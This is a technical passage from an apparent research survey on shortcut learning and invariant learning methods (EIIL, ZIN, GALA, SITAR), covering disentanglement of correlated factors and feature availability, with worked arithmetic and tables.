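EIIL first searches for a split of the training data into two environments that makes the relation between a reference classifier's predictions and the label vary as much as possible across them. The reference classifier is usually trained by ERM. EIIL then trains a model from scratch on those environments with an invariant learning method, such as IRM. Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference classifier uses only the spurious feature, the best split puts the examples where this feature matches the label in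 one environment and the rest in the other.

In the counterexample, the best classifier on the pooled data always follows colour, because colour is right in 65% of the cases where the two features disagree (0.2125 out of 0.325). EIIL therefore divides the examples by whether colour matches the label, which makes colour right 100% of the time in one environment and 0% in the other. Shape is right 75% of the time in both (0.6375/0.85 and 0.1125/0.15), so it looks stable. The second stage keeps shape and discards colour, even when colour is the core feature.

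EIIL thus needs the reference classifier to follow the shortcut. When ERM is the reference, this usually means that the shortcut has to predict the label better than the intended feature does. Creager and colleagues tested this by changing the share of flipped labels in ColorMNIST. Colour matches the label 85% of the time on average, so shape becomes the better predictor once fewer than 15% of labels are flipped. EIIL matched or beat IRM when more than 20% were flipped, but failed when fewer than 10% were, where ERM did well. When they replaced the ERM reference with a hand-coded classifier that used only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level, but writing that classifier requires knowing the shortcut.

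A synthetic experiment that Lin and colleagues designed for another purpose fits the same pattern. The core feature matches the label 90% of the time. The spurious feature matches it 99.9% of the time in the first half of a period and less often in the second half. The table gives accuracy in the worst of four test environments.

| Spurious match rate, pooled | Core match rate | ERM | EIIL |
|---|---|---|---|
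| 85% | 90% | 57.3% | 16.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% |
| 95% | 90% | 23.4% | 53.8% |

EIIL does much worse than ERM when the core feature is the stronger one and much better when the shortcut is. (The match rates leave out the random noise that Lin and colleagues added to both features.)

On Waterbirds, where the bird should predict the label better than the background does, EIIL still raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%. Creager and colleagues got better results when they did not fully train the reference classifier. They suspect that ERM picks up easy features such as background colour early in training. If so, EIIL succeeded because the background is easy to learn, and the background's correlation with the label mattered little.

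EIIL can also fail when a dataset contains several shortcuts. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) considers two binary shortcuts, one stronger than the other, that are independent given the label. EIIL divides the data by the stronger shortcut. The weaker one then matches the label equally often in both environments, so the final classifier relies on it as if it were a core feature. The paper also shows that the inferred environments need equal label proportions. On MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, one inferred environment had 2.87 examples of the first class for every example of the second, and the other had 0.17. The paper's own method fixes both problems in theory, but it still starts from a reference classifier that encodes the spurious correlation.

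Research on backdoor attacks faces a similar limit. In these attacks, someone plants altered examples in a training set so that the model later reacts to a hidden trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) argues that nobody can distinguish a planted feature from a natural one without assumptions about the data. The paper's defence assumes that the planted feature is the strongest one in the training set. This resembles the ordering assumption, though an attacker can partly control the strength of a trigger, unlike that of an accidental shortcut, which nobody chooses.

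### Auxiliary variables

Lin and colleagues' own remedy is to add information. Their method, also called ZIN, uses an auxiliary variable Z that accompanies each example, such as the time or place at which somebody took a photograph. Z doesn't have to identify the environments. ZIN learns a function of Z that assigns each example to one of K environments, and trains the classifier at the same time:

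loss = R(ω, Φ) + λ Σₖ [Rₖ(ω, Φ) − Rₖ(ωₖ, Φ)]

Here Φ extracts features from the input, ω is a classifier that all environments share, and ωₖ is a classifier fitted to environment k alone. R is the average loss over all the data, and Rₖ is the loss in environment k. The sum measures how much the separate classifiers reduce the loss compared with the shared one. If Φ extracts only core features, the separate classifiers give no reduction, because those features have the same relation to the label in every environment. ZIN chooses the environments to maximize this sum, and Φ and ω to minimize the whole loss.

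This works under two conditions. Write H(Y|X) for the lowest loss that any classifier can reach when it sees only X.

1. For every division of the data that depends only on Z, knowing the environment must not improve predictions from the core features: H(Y|core, environment) = H(Y|core).
2. For every spurious feature, some division based on Z must improve predictions from it: H(Y|spurious) must exceed H(Y|spurious, environment) by a fixed positive amount.

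Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient and also necessary when the method selects from a list of features, given further assumptions about the features and the classifier.

The first condition rules out computing Z from the training data. If Z were the label itself, ZIN could put all examples of one class in the first environment and all examples of the other in the second. The environment would then determine the label, and every feature would look unstable, including the core feature. The same problem arises when Z is a function of both inputs and labels, or when the method can assign each example to an environment freely, as in EIIL.

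On the synthetic data, with time as Z, ZIN reached worst-case accuracies of 85.4%, 82.9% and 75.9% in the three settings in the table, within 0.6 percentage points of IRM with the true environments. On CelebA, the task was to detect smiling in a training set where smiling correlates with gender. Lin and colleagues withheld gender and used other annotations, such as "young" and "eyeglasses", as Z. With one annotation, ZIN's worst-case accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. It rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. IRM with environments based on gender reached 75.0%.

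A poorly chosen Z weakens the method. In a test of land cover classification from satellite data, with Africa as the test region, accuracy was 66.1% with location as Z, 62.5% with climate as Z, and 58.3% with ERM. Lin and colleagues explain that climate itself helps predict land cover, which violates the first condition. Someone has to know enough about how the data arose to judge this, because the training data can't confirm that the conditions hold.

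### A consistent order in either direction

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) start partly from that objection in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*. They study graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, for which auxiliary information is often missing or expensive. They look instead for the weakest assumptions under which a method could find the core part of a graph without environments, and present a method, GALA, based on those assumptions.

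Their basic model is the two-piece graph. The core piece indicates the wrong class at a flip rate α that is the same in every environment, and the spurious piece does so at a flip rate βₑ that depends on the environment e. Apart from the graphs, this is the two-bit version of ColorMNIST.

The first assumption, variation sufficiency, is that for every spurious piece, at least two training environments differ in how that piece relates to the label, while the core piece's relation to the label stays the same. Otherwise the spurious piece would look as stable as the core one, even to someone who knew the environments.

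The second assumption, variation consistency, concerns which piece is stronger. Suppose α is 0.2 and βₑ is 0.1 in one environment and 0.3 in the other. The spurious piece is stronger in the first environment and weaker in the second, but both pieces have a flip rate of 0.2 in the pooled data, so exchanging them would leave that data unchanged. To exclude this case, Chen and colleagues require H(C|Y) ≠ H(S|Y) in every environment, meaning that knowing the label must leave different amounts of uncertainty about the two pieces. Taken literally, this condition permits the example, because the strengths differ in each environment. Their explanation makes clear that the order of strength should also stay the same.

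Variation consistency is weaker than the ordering assumption, because either feature may be stronger, as long as the same one is stronger in every environment. Process A satisfies both assumptions, while process B satisfies only variation consistency. But the weaker assumption also gives a method less information, because the method can't infer from a consistent order whether the stronger feature is core or spurious.

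Earlier graph methods each assumed either that the spurious part of a graph correlates more strongly with the label or that the core part does. DisC, as Chen and colleagues describe it, assumes the spurious part is stronger. It learns that part first, with a larger learning step, and treats what remains as core. CIGA assumes the core part is stronger and looks for the subgraph that graphs of the same class have most in common. If the spurious part is stronger, CIGA selects it instead.

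GALA aims to find the core part of a graph whether the core or the spurious part is more strongly correlated with the label. It trains an assistant model by ERM, separates the graphs that the assistant classifies correctly from those it misclassifies, and looks for the subgraph that graphs of the same class share across the two sets. When the spurious part is stronger, the assistant relies on it, so the spurious part matches the right class in the first set and the wrong class in the second. Graphs of the same class then share only the core part across the sets. When the core part is stronger, Chen and colleagues argue that the assistant learns both parts and that the method still selects the core part.

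The tests used graphs made of a core piece and a spurious piece, with three classes, so guessing gives about 33% accuracy. Each column heading lists the strength of the core piece first, then that of the spurious piece.

| Method | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.7 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.3% | 75.7% | 51.4% | 42.7% |
| DisC | 60.5% | 54.3% | 45.1% | 39.4% |
| CIGA | 84.0% | 83.2% | 57.9% | 43.6% |
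| GALA | 84.3% | 83.7% | 76.4% | 72.5% |
| Oracle | 84.7% | 85.4% | 84.3% | 78.4% |

CIGA does well only when its assumption about which piece is stronger, the core or the spurious one, is correct. DisC does poorly in both cases, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to the method destroying too much of what the model has learned. GALA comes close to the oracle when the core piece is stronger and does far better than the other methods when the spurious piece is stronger.

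GALA also had the highest average accuracy on each of eight more realistic datasets, but most of its gain over ERM came from ColorMNIST converted to graphs, where it reached 68.9% compared with 21.6% for ERM. On the other seven, six of which concern drug discovery, its average lead over ERM was about 2 percentage points.

### Does GALA resolve the counterexample?

The numbers don't support Chen and colleagues' statement that variation consistency resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample. In process A, X₂ (80% and 90%) is stronger than X₁ (75%) in both environments. In process B, X₂ (85%) is also stronger than X₁ (80% and 70%) in both. The order is consistent in each process and the spurious feature varies between environments, so both processes satisfy both assumptions, yet their pooled data are identical. Chen and colleagues' proof of their own impossibility result also works when the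 two pooled flip rates differ.

The theorem that guarantees GALA's success also requires that, given the label, the spurious subgraphs in the assistant's correct and incorrect sets share no information. Chen and colleagues regard this as a consequence of variation sufficiency, but variation sufficiency concerns the hidden environments, and splitting the data by the assistant's errors may not separate those environments. In process B, an assistant that follows the stronger feature splits the data by whether the core feature matches the label. The spurious feature then matches the label 75% of the time in both sets, so GALA would have the same problem as EIIL.

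Three things could have helped GALA succeed in both directions. The four test datasets include no mirror-image pair, such as strengths of 0.7 and 0.9 in one dataset and 0.9 and 0.7 in another, so no method had to give two different answers to the same label statistics. The core and spurious subgraphs can also differ in shape, which gives a network a basis for selecting one over the other. Finally, the theorem takes the size of the core subgraph as given. The results are good evidence that GALA works on these graphs, but they don't show that a consistent order is enough in general.

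Guessing wrongly which feature is spurious can also make the data worse. Some graph methods generate new training examples by combining the supposed core piece of one graph with the supposed spurious piece of another, keeping the first graph's label. Chen and colleagues calculate the effect of confusing the two pieces when the pooled flip rates are 0.25 for the core piece and 0.15 for the spurious one. In the new examples, the core piece has a flip rate of 0.5, so it carries no information about the label, while the spurious piece's rate stays at 0.15.

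### Identifiable but hard to compute

Known environments remove the ambiguity between processes A and B, but finding the core feature may still take too long. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs problems in which the data uniquely determine the core feature, but no efficient algorithm is expected to find it.

Zhou and colleagues construct a problem in which each input has many coordinates and the label depends on a hidden combination of a few of them. One extra coordinate, the shortcut, equals the label multiplied by a factor that differs between environments, plus noise. A score that rewards prediction and penalises instability has its unique maximum at the hidden combination. Exhaustive search can find this maximum with a moderate number of examples, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A fast algorithm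 that came close to this maximum would also solve another search problem that they assume to be hard. Two environments are enough for this result.

The result depends on that assumption, which is motivated by the planted clique problem. The task in that problem is to find a hidden group of fully connected nodes in a random graph, and researchers widely believe it is hard. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that their assumption follows from the problem's hardness.

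In this construction, the core feature is hard to find, although the shortcut is easy to detect because its covariance with the label changes between the two environments. A ranking by label correlation might therefore identify the shortcut correctly, but removing it would still leave a classifier with nothing it could learn in a reasonable time.

The construction is a worst case. Zhou and colleagues also describe easier cases, including datasets in which the spurious features' correlations with the label vary noticeably between environments while those of the core features stay stable. They think ColorMNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds roughly fit this description. For such data, they suggest computing each feature's label correlation in each environment and comparing the highest value with the lowest. In Lin and colleagues' counterexample, this difference is 0 for the core feature and 0.2 for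 the spurious one in both processes A and B.

How well this works depends on how much the shortcut's relationship to the label differs between environments. If it doesn't differ at all, even unlimited data can't identify the core feature. In one model that Zhou and colleagues analyse, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures the difference between environments, so halving γ quadruples that number. In their synthetic tests, the share of selected coordinates that were core rose from 20% at γ = 0.1 to 100% at γ = 0.6.

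## What the correlation of one latent dimension measures

The features in these theorems are already separated, into X₁ and X₂ or into a digit's shape and colour. SITAR instead works with the coordinates an encoder produces. A coordinate's correlation with the label depends on how well the underlying factor predicts the label and on how the encoder has distributed that factor over its latent dimensions.

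### A core factor spread over many dimensions

Suppose a core factor has a label correlation of 0.9, and an encoder spreads it evenly over 16 uncorrelated latent dimensions with variance 1. The sum of these dimensions has variance 16, so the factor, scaled to variance 1, is the sum divided by 4. Its correlation with the label is the sum of the 16 separate correlations divided by 4. Each dimension therefore has a label correlation of

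0.9 / 4 = 0.225

If a core factor with a label correlation of 0.9 is spread evenly across 16 latent dimensions and a shortcut with a correlation of 0.6 occupies just one, the shortcut's dimension ranks first by a wide margin, even though the core factor predicts the label much better. The encoder hasn't lost any information about the core factor, since a linear classifier that adds up the 16 dimensions recovers the full 0.9. Scoring each dimension separately doesn't show this.

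SITAR would work in this example even though the ordering assumption is false for the factors themselves. Its penalty grows with the square of a dimension's correlation, so the penalty for relying on the core factor is a sixteenth of what it would be if one dimension held the whole factor. But if the shortcut has the correlation of 0.9 and occupies 16 dimensions, while a core factor with 0.6 has one dimension to itself, SITAR penalises the core factor more than the shortcut. The backgrounds in Waterbirds, which Yang and colleagues suspect are hard to encode compactly, could be such a shortcut.

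The arithmetic suggests how label correlation could act as a proxy for simplicity, which is how Pal and colleagues treat it. A simple factor fits into one dimension and keeps its whole correlation, while the encoder splits a complex factor across several dimensions, each with a weaker correlation. ColorMNIST seems to follow this pattern. No single visual property separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and the dimensions that changed the digit's shape had low scores, although shape as a whole has a label correlation of 0.5.

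Encoding matters even more when the factors are equally predictive. Pal and colleagues removed every shortcut-conflicting example from the training set for their pixel experiments on CelebA and Waterbirds. The shortcut and the core feature then both match every label, apart from labelling errors, so each has a label correlation of about 1. Any gap between the scores of their latent dimensions comes from how the encoder represents the two features.

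### Rotations and non-linear relations

Rotating the latent space gives every image new coordinates without changing the distances between images or losing information. It does change the label correlations. Take two uncorrelated dimensions with variance 1, one encoding a shortcut with a label correlation of 0.6 and the other a core factor with 0.5. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the new dimensions are the sum and the difference of the old ones, each divided by √2:

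(0.6 + 0.5) / √2 = 0.78

(0.6 − 0.5) / √2 = 0.07

The top-ranked dimension is now an equal mixture of the shortcut and the core factor, and it scores higher than either factor alone. Noise on this dimension obscures both factors equally. If the dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a rotation preserves the sum of their squared correlations with the label (0.61 here) but can divide it among the dimensions in any way.

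Pearson's coefficient measures only linear relations, so it also misses features that predict the label only in combination. Suppose that at one hospital, X-rays of sick patients have a marker on the left and those of healthy patients have it on the right, while another hospital does the reverse. If both hospitals and both diagnoses are equally common, neither the marker's position nor the hospital correlates with the diagnosis, but together they determine it. This is an exclusive-or relation. Rotation cannot reveal it, because every linear combination of the two variables also has zero correlation with the label. A classifier with a hidden layer, such as SITAR's, can still learn it.

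A low correlation is weak evidence that a dimension carries little information. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimating Autoencoder (IDEA) Using CancelOut Layer and a Projected Loss* (2025) gives an example from synthetic data with known coefficients. Training made the latent variables uncorrelated with one another, but they still encoded combinations of the coefficients. One variable had almost no correlation with any coefficient, yet leaving it out raised the reconstruction error considerably.

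### Training alone doesn't fix the axes

The standard normal distribution in the VAE loss is unchanged by rotation. If the latent space is rotated and the reverse rotation is added to the decoder, the model generates the same images with the same probabilities, but each dimension now encodes a mixture of the original dimensions. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved more generally that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without inductive biases in both the model and the data, because infinitely many entangled representations explain the same observations equally well.

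The theorem resembles the one in *ZIN*, but here the same data are compatible with different axes rather than different core features. Locatello and colleagues also observed in their experiments that they apparently couldn't identify the well-disentangled models without supervision. So someone who trains beta-VAEs with several values of β and several random seeds can't reliably choose the best-separated one without labels for the factors.

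Yet VAEs do disentangle some datasets, so they must have a useful bias. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) attributes much of this bias to the encoder's normal distribution, which has a separate standard deviation for each dimension and no correlations between dimensions. This favours dimensions whose effects on the image are orthogonal, meaning that small changes in two different dimensions move the image in perpendicular directions in pixel space. When Simon and colleagues replaced this distribution with a more flexible one, DCI, a standard disentanglement score, fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites (simple flat shapes) and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes (rendered objects in a room).

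Simon and colleagues also prove that two conditions are enough to recover the factors, up to their order and the scale of each one:

1. The factors affect the observations in orthogonal directions.
2. Every combination of factor values is possible.

The factors don't have to be statistically independent to be recovered. In tests on synthetic data, models trained without the orthogonality constraint consistently failed to recover them, while models trained with it often recovered them almost perfectly, whether or not the factors depended on each other. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) likewise derives conditions from how factors generate the data instead of from their statistics.

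Simon and colleagues' result is more compatible with the impossibility theorem than they suggest by presenting it as a challenge. Orthogonality is itself an inductive bias, and they proved that it is sufficient when every combination can occur. Requiring every combination to be possible is a problem for shortcut detection. A training set with no shortcut-conflicting examples has no landbirds on water, so it violates this condition, and the result does not guarantee that a model would encode the bird and the background separately.

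### Correlated factors share latent codes

Most datasets with a shortcut contain some examples where the shortcut and the core feature conflict, but the two are still correlated because both are correlated with the label. In the example with 16 dimensions, two factors with label correlations of 0.9 and 0.6 must be correlated, because otherwise they would together explain 117% of the label's variance (0.81 + 0.36). In ColorMNIST, colour and shape are independent once the label is known, so their correlation is the product of their label correlations, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

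Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, studied what VAEs do with such factors. They took three image datasets in which the factors normally vary independently and sampled new training sets so that two of the factors followed each other:

p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the two factors and α matches their scales. A smaller σ means a stronger correlation. They set σ to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.7 times the factors' range, which corresponds to Pearson correlations of roughly 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. They trained six kinds of VAE, including the beta-VAE, each with six settings and five random seeds per setting. This gave 180 models for each combination of dataset and correlation strength, and 2,880 in total. Later experiments with extra supervision raised the total to 4,260.

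Träuble and colleagues scored each pair of factors by how difficult the two are to separate using their latent codes. The table compares the correlated pair's score with the median of the other pairs.

| Dataset and pair of factors | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Shapes3D: other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
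| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| dSprites: other pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two degrees of freedom | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| MPI3D: other pairs | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Entanglement increased with correlation on all three datasets, though the effect was large only on Shapes3D. Even the Shapes3D model with the best DCI score, out of 180 trained at σ = 0.2, mixed size and viewing angle in two latent dimensions. One dimension followed the line along which both factors increase together, and the other captured deviations from that line.

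VAEs tend to entangle correlated factors because their prior treats the latent dimensions as independent. In Träuble and colleagues' example, a model with one dimension for foot length and another for body height would generate tall people with tiny feet as often as if the two were independent. Such people are rare in the data, so the model would fit worse than one whose dimensions encode overall size and deviation from the usual proportions. Träuble and colleagues prove that, assuming a smooth, invertible map between factors and latent dimensions, a model with an independent prior can match the distribution of data with correlated factors exactly only if its representation is entangled. Real VAEs only approximate this optimum, so a trained model may still encode the factors in separate dimensions.

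*Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem for reinforcement learning agents. If an object's colour is correlated with its size, two independent features cannot represent them separately. An unfamiliar combination of colour and size then changes the feature that encodes both, and the agent may act wrongly even though it has already learned what to do with an object of that size.

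### What shared codes do to the score

ColorMNIST illustrates the consequence for SITAR. Code colour and shape as −1 and +1, and suppose that one latent dimension encodes their sum and another their difference. These dimensions are uncorrelated with each other, which suits the prior better than separate dimensions for colour and shape. Their label correlations are

sum: (0.8 + 0.5) / √(2 + 2 · 0.4) = 0.78

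difference: (0.8 − 0.5) / √(2 − 2 · 0.4) = 0.27

SITAR would give the sum about eight times the penalty weight of the difference. A classifier that completely ignored the sum, the top-ranked dimension, would still depend on the colour shortcut. It would have to guess whenever colour and shape agree, and it would follow colour when they disagree, because colour is right more often in the training data. On images with reversed colours, it would be right about 18% of the time.

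A strong spurious correlation should make a shortcut easy to find by its label correlation, but it also tends to make the shortcut harder to separate from the core feature, which partly undermines the score. How much this matters depends on the data. Träuble and colleagues correlated factors that each vary along a single scale. In ColorMNIST, the division of digits into 0 to 4 and 5 to 9 is not a scale that a VAE would naturally learn, which may be why one dimension can encode almost nothing but colour.

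The entangled models still encoded both factors, but along the wrong axes. Träuble and colleagues showed that one such model could reconstruct combinations of size and viewing angle that had essentially zero probability in training, and that the latent codes of these combinations extended the existing grid in a sensible way. With 100 labelled examples, a linear regression from the two entangled dimensions to the true factors reduced the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17. But those labels record the factors themselves, so someone has to know the shortcut before collecting them.

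An overall disentanglement metric may not reveal the problem either, since Träuble and colleagues found that averaging over all factors can hide one entangled pair. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) replaces the independence penalty with a requirement that recombined factors produce valid images. On Shapes3D, its DCI score was 0.84 without correlation and about 0.80 with one, two or three correlated pairs. The small drop is encouraging, but the average doesn't show how well the method separated the correlated factors from each other.

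Other recent work replaces independence with conditional independence. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) argues that when attributes are correlated, the true latent factors are independent only after conditioning on a "mode", a finer category within one attribute, and that learned representations should be too. Dunion and colleagues condition on an agent's previous features and actions, which improved its performance under changed correlations by an average of 77% over the algorithm they started from. A set of separate photographs has no such history to condition on. According to *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026), disentanglement under correlated variables has been studied relatively little, and forcing latent dimensions to be independent when variables are correlated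 degrades the model.

### SITAR with different values of β

Pal and colleagues tested how much SITAR depends on disentanglement by varying β on ColorMNIST with the noise strength fixed at α = 1. At low β, label correlation was spread over many dimensions instead of peaking on one, and accuracy on reversed colours was about 10%, the same as for ERM. Once β reached 1, the scores peaked on the colour dimension and accuracy rose towards the 75% ceiling. They conclude that the method requires disentanglement.

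The experiment supports that conclusion, but β also affects the range of the latent values. The pull towards the standard normal distribution keeps them within a range of about 1. With a very small β, the encoder can spread them much more widely, and noise of a fixed size then barely changes the classifier's input. SITAR would lose much of its effect even if colour still had its own dimension. Pal and colleagues found that a very small α also gives ERM-like accuracy, so weak noise alone can produce the same failure. Scaling the noise to each dimension's spread would distinguish the two explanations.

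We can't tell how pure the colour dimension is from its score of 0.72, because the mixture of colour and shape calculated above would score 0.78. The latent traversals that Pal and colleagues inspected by eye are better evidence of its purity.

### Pretrained image representations

Large pretrained networks provide a less artificial test of whether spurious features line up with single coordinates. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) examined three such networks on Waterbirds. Using a mask of the bird in each training image, they measured whether each neuron in the representation responded mainly to the bird or to the background. They then trained a linear classifier on only the neurons most focused on the bird.

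Keeping only the best 100 of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50, an image network, raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. A linear classifier trained on data with balanced backgrounds reached 82.9%, so selecting neurons closed only about a third of the gap, even though the selection used far more information than label correlation does. When Darbinyan and colleagues randomly rotated the representation before selecting, worst-group accuracy was only 55.8% with 300 neurons. The original axes of ResNet-50 evidently have some relation to bird and background, which a random rotation destroys.

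Removing background neurons also improved RegNetY, another network trained with labels, but it made DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, worse. DINOv2 seems to have no neurons clearly devoted to the background, so there was nothing suitable to remove, and a rotation made much less difference.

A linear transformation could separate much of what the neurons mixed. Darbinyan and colleagues trained a linear autoencoder to divide the ResNet-50 representation into parts for the bird, the background and everything else. A classifier on the bird part reached 78.7%, and 81.7% after they reduced that part to its 20 main directions of variation. But training the autoencoder required group annotations for every training image, both to identify the background and to rebalance the groups.

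On pretrained networks, SITAR scores the dimensions of its beta-VAE rather than the original neurons, and these may be better aligned with the shortcut. But the beta-VAE has to learn those dimensions from correlated data without group annotations, whereas the linear autoencoder was trained with both group annotations and balanced groups.

### More than two classes

When a task has more than two classes, renumbering them can change a feature's rank, so even perfectly separated dimensions can get misleading scores.

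Pal and colleagues evaluated SITAR on Biased Action Recognition (BAR), a dataset of photographs showing six actions, each with a typical background in the training set. Their formula for the score treats the label as a single real number. Suppose the six classes are equally common, have the numbers 0 to 5, and each have a background that appears in every image of that class and in no others. A latent dimension that is 1 for one background and 0 for the rest then has one of these label correlations:

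| Number of the class with that background | Label correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 0.65 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.39 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.13 |

All six backgrounds predict their class perfectly, but the formula would give the background of class 0 a penalty weight 25 times that of class 2, purely because of how the classes are numbered. An easy remedy is to compute a separate correlation for each class, with the label coded as 1 for that class and 0 for the others, and keep the largest. Every background in this example would then score 1. ColorMNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds have two classes, so their results don't depend on the numbering.

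### Chance correlations in small batches

Estimating the scores from mini-batches adds another source of error. In a batch of 128, the chance correlation between the label and any one unrelated dimension is usually small, but the largest across many dimensions can be substantial. Pal and colleagues use 512 latent dimensions in the experiments on pretrained ResNet-50 representations. If all of them were independent of one another and of the label, the largest absolute correlation in a typical batch would be about 0.28, which is higher than the true correlation of 0.225 in the example of the spread-out core factor.

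Unbalanced classes make the estimates noisier. About 15% of the faces in CelebA have blond hair, so a batch of 128 contains around 19 of them. If SITAR's correction for class imbalance gives both classes equal total weight, those 19 faces carry half the weight in the estimate, and the largest correlation expected by chance among 512 dimensions rises to about 0.4.

Training reduces the harm, because a different dimension scores highest by chance in each batch. The penalty depends on the squared score, so the average squared score over many batches matters most. For an unrelated dimension and balanced classes, this average is 1/127, or about 0.008, compared with about 0.52 for a dimension whose true correlation is 0.72. A strong shortcut in a single dimension therefore stands out during training. For a true correlation of 0.1, the average is about 0.018, and almost half of that is due to chance,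 so the penalty on a weak or widely spread shortcut is hard to distinguish from the penalty on irrelevant dimensions.

Computing the scores over the whole training set would give much better estimates. With the 4,795 images in Waterbirds, the largest chance correlation among 512 unrelated dimensions would be below 0.05 if the classes were balanced, and slightly above 0.05 if the actual, unbalanced classes were weighted equally. But SITAR's encoder changes at every step, so the scores would have to be recomputed regularly to stay current. A running average over recent batches is a compromise that takes less computation.

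## Experiments that separate predictive strength from ease of learning

If an encoder gave every feature its own latent dimension, label correlation would correctly rank the features by how well they predict the label, but a network doesn't rely on features in that order. In the blue-patch experiment on CelebA, for example, the classifier relied more on the patch than on hair colour, even though hair colour predicted the label better. To measure how far ease of learning can outweigh predictive strength, researchers have to vary one while holding the other fixed.

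In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how well the feature indicates the label, regardless of how a network uses it. Availability is how easily a network extracts and uses the feature, apart from its predictivity.

### Two features with adjustable strength and ease

Each example in the synthetic data has a label y, either −1 or +1, and two latent features, a core feature z_c and a potential shortcut z_s. Within each class, each feature follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance 1, so the class means lie on opposite sides of zero. The two features have a covariance of 0.6 within each class. A feature's predictivity ρ is the probability that its sign matches the label, which is 90% when μ = 1.28 and 85% when μ = 1.04.

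The network doesn't receive the two features themselves. It receives 100 numbers that mix them:

x = a_s · z_s · w_s + a_c · z_c · w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random vectors of length 1, and a_s and a_c are amplification factors. Raising the ratio a_s/a_c makes the shortcut more available without changing its predictivity. Hermann and colleagues also varied availability by nesting, which means passing a feature's contribution through random non-linear layers that the trained network has to undo.

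A feature in this data has a label correlation of μ/√(1 + μ²), which is 0.79 at 90% predictivity and 0.72 at 85%. The amplification factor doesn't appear in the formula because Pearson's coefficient divides by the standard deviation. Ranking the two features by label correlation therefore gives the same order whether the shortcut's amplification is equal to the core feature's or 64 times greater.

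To see which feature a trained network uses, Hermann and colleagues recorded its decisions on a 30-by-30 grid of values for z_s and z_c. Reliance is +1 if the decisions follow only the shortcut, −1 if they follow only the core feature, and 0 if they follow both equally. Some use of the shortcut is justified, since it does carry information about the label, so they subtracted the reliance of the statistically optimal classifier, which they found by linear discriminant analysis:

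shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

The optimal weights are proportional to μ_s − 0.6μ_c for the shortcut and μ_c − 0.6μ_s for the core feature. When the shortcut is 85% predictive and the core feature is 90% predictive, these expressions equal 0.27 and 0.66, so the optimal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut.

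### When networks prefer the weaker feature

The standard network had eight layers of 128 units with the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, and was trained on 3,200 examples. When both features had a predictivity of 90%, the network relied more on the more amplified one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, the network relied more on it even when it was less predictive. Hermann and colleagues illustrate one network with a shortcut bias of 0.53.

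Adding layers increased the bias toward the shortcut when the shortcut had 85% predictivity and 64 times the amplification of the core feature. In networks of depth 2, with equally predictive features and an amplification ratio of 32, ReLU and tanh activations both produced a larger bias than linear ones. Linear networks were relatively unbiased throughout, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to create a bias. When both features were equally amplified, networks relied more on the one with fewer layers of nesting to undo.

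Ratios of 32 and 64 are extreme, but a much smaller ratio was enough in a test with images. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on images of a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two features. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when the circle was less predictive.

They then sampled training sets from Waterbirds in which the bird had a predictivity of 99% and the background's predictivity varied. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with conflicting backgrounds fell much more steeply than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or turning the background grey all raised accuracy on those images. Turning a forest grey doesn't change which birds appear with it, so its correlation with the label stays the same, but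 the network relies on it less.

Availability might still affect SITAR's scores indirectly. A VAE's reconstruction error is summed over pixels, so training favors encoding a large background accurately and may lose the details of a small bird. The dimensions for the bird would then correlate with the label less than the bird itself does, and the background could rank highest. That ranking would be correct, but it would result from the encoder representing small objects poorly, and the method would fail for a small shortcut such as a hospital's mark in the corner of an X-ray.

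### Learning speed and the neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) gives a mathematical account of why some features are easier to learn. For a network f with parameters ω, it compares the gradients at two inputs:

K(x, x′) = ∇_ω f(x) · ∇_ω f(x′)

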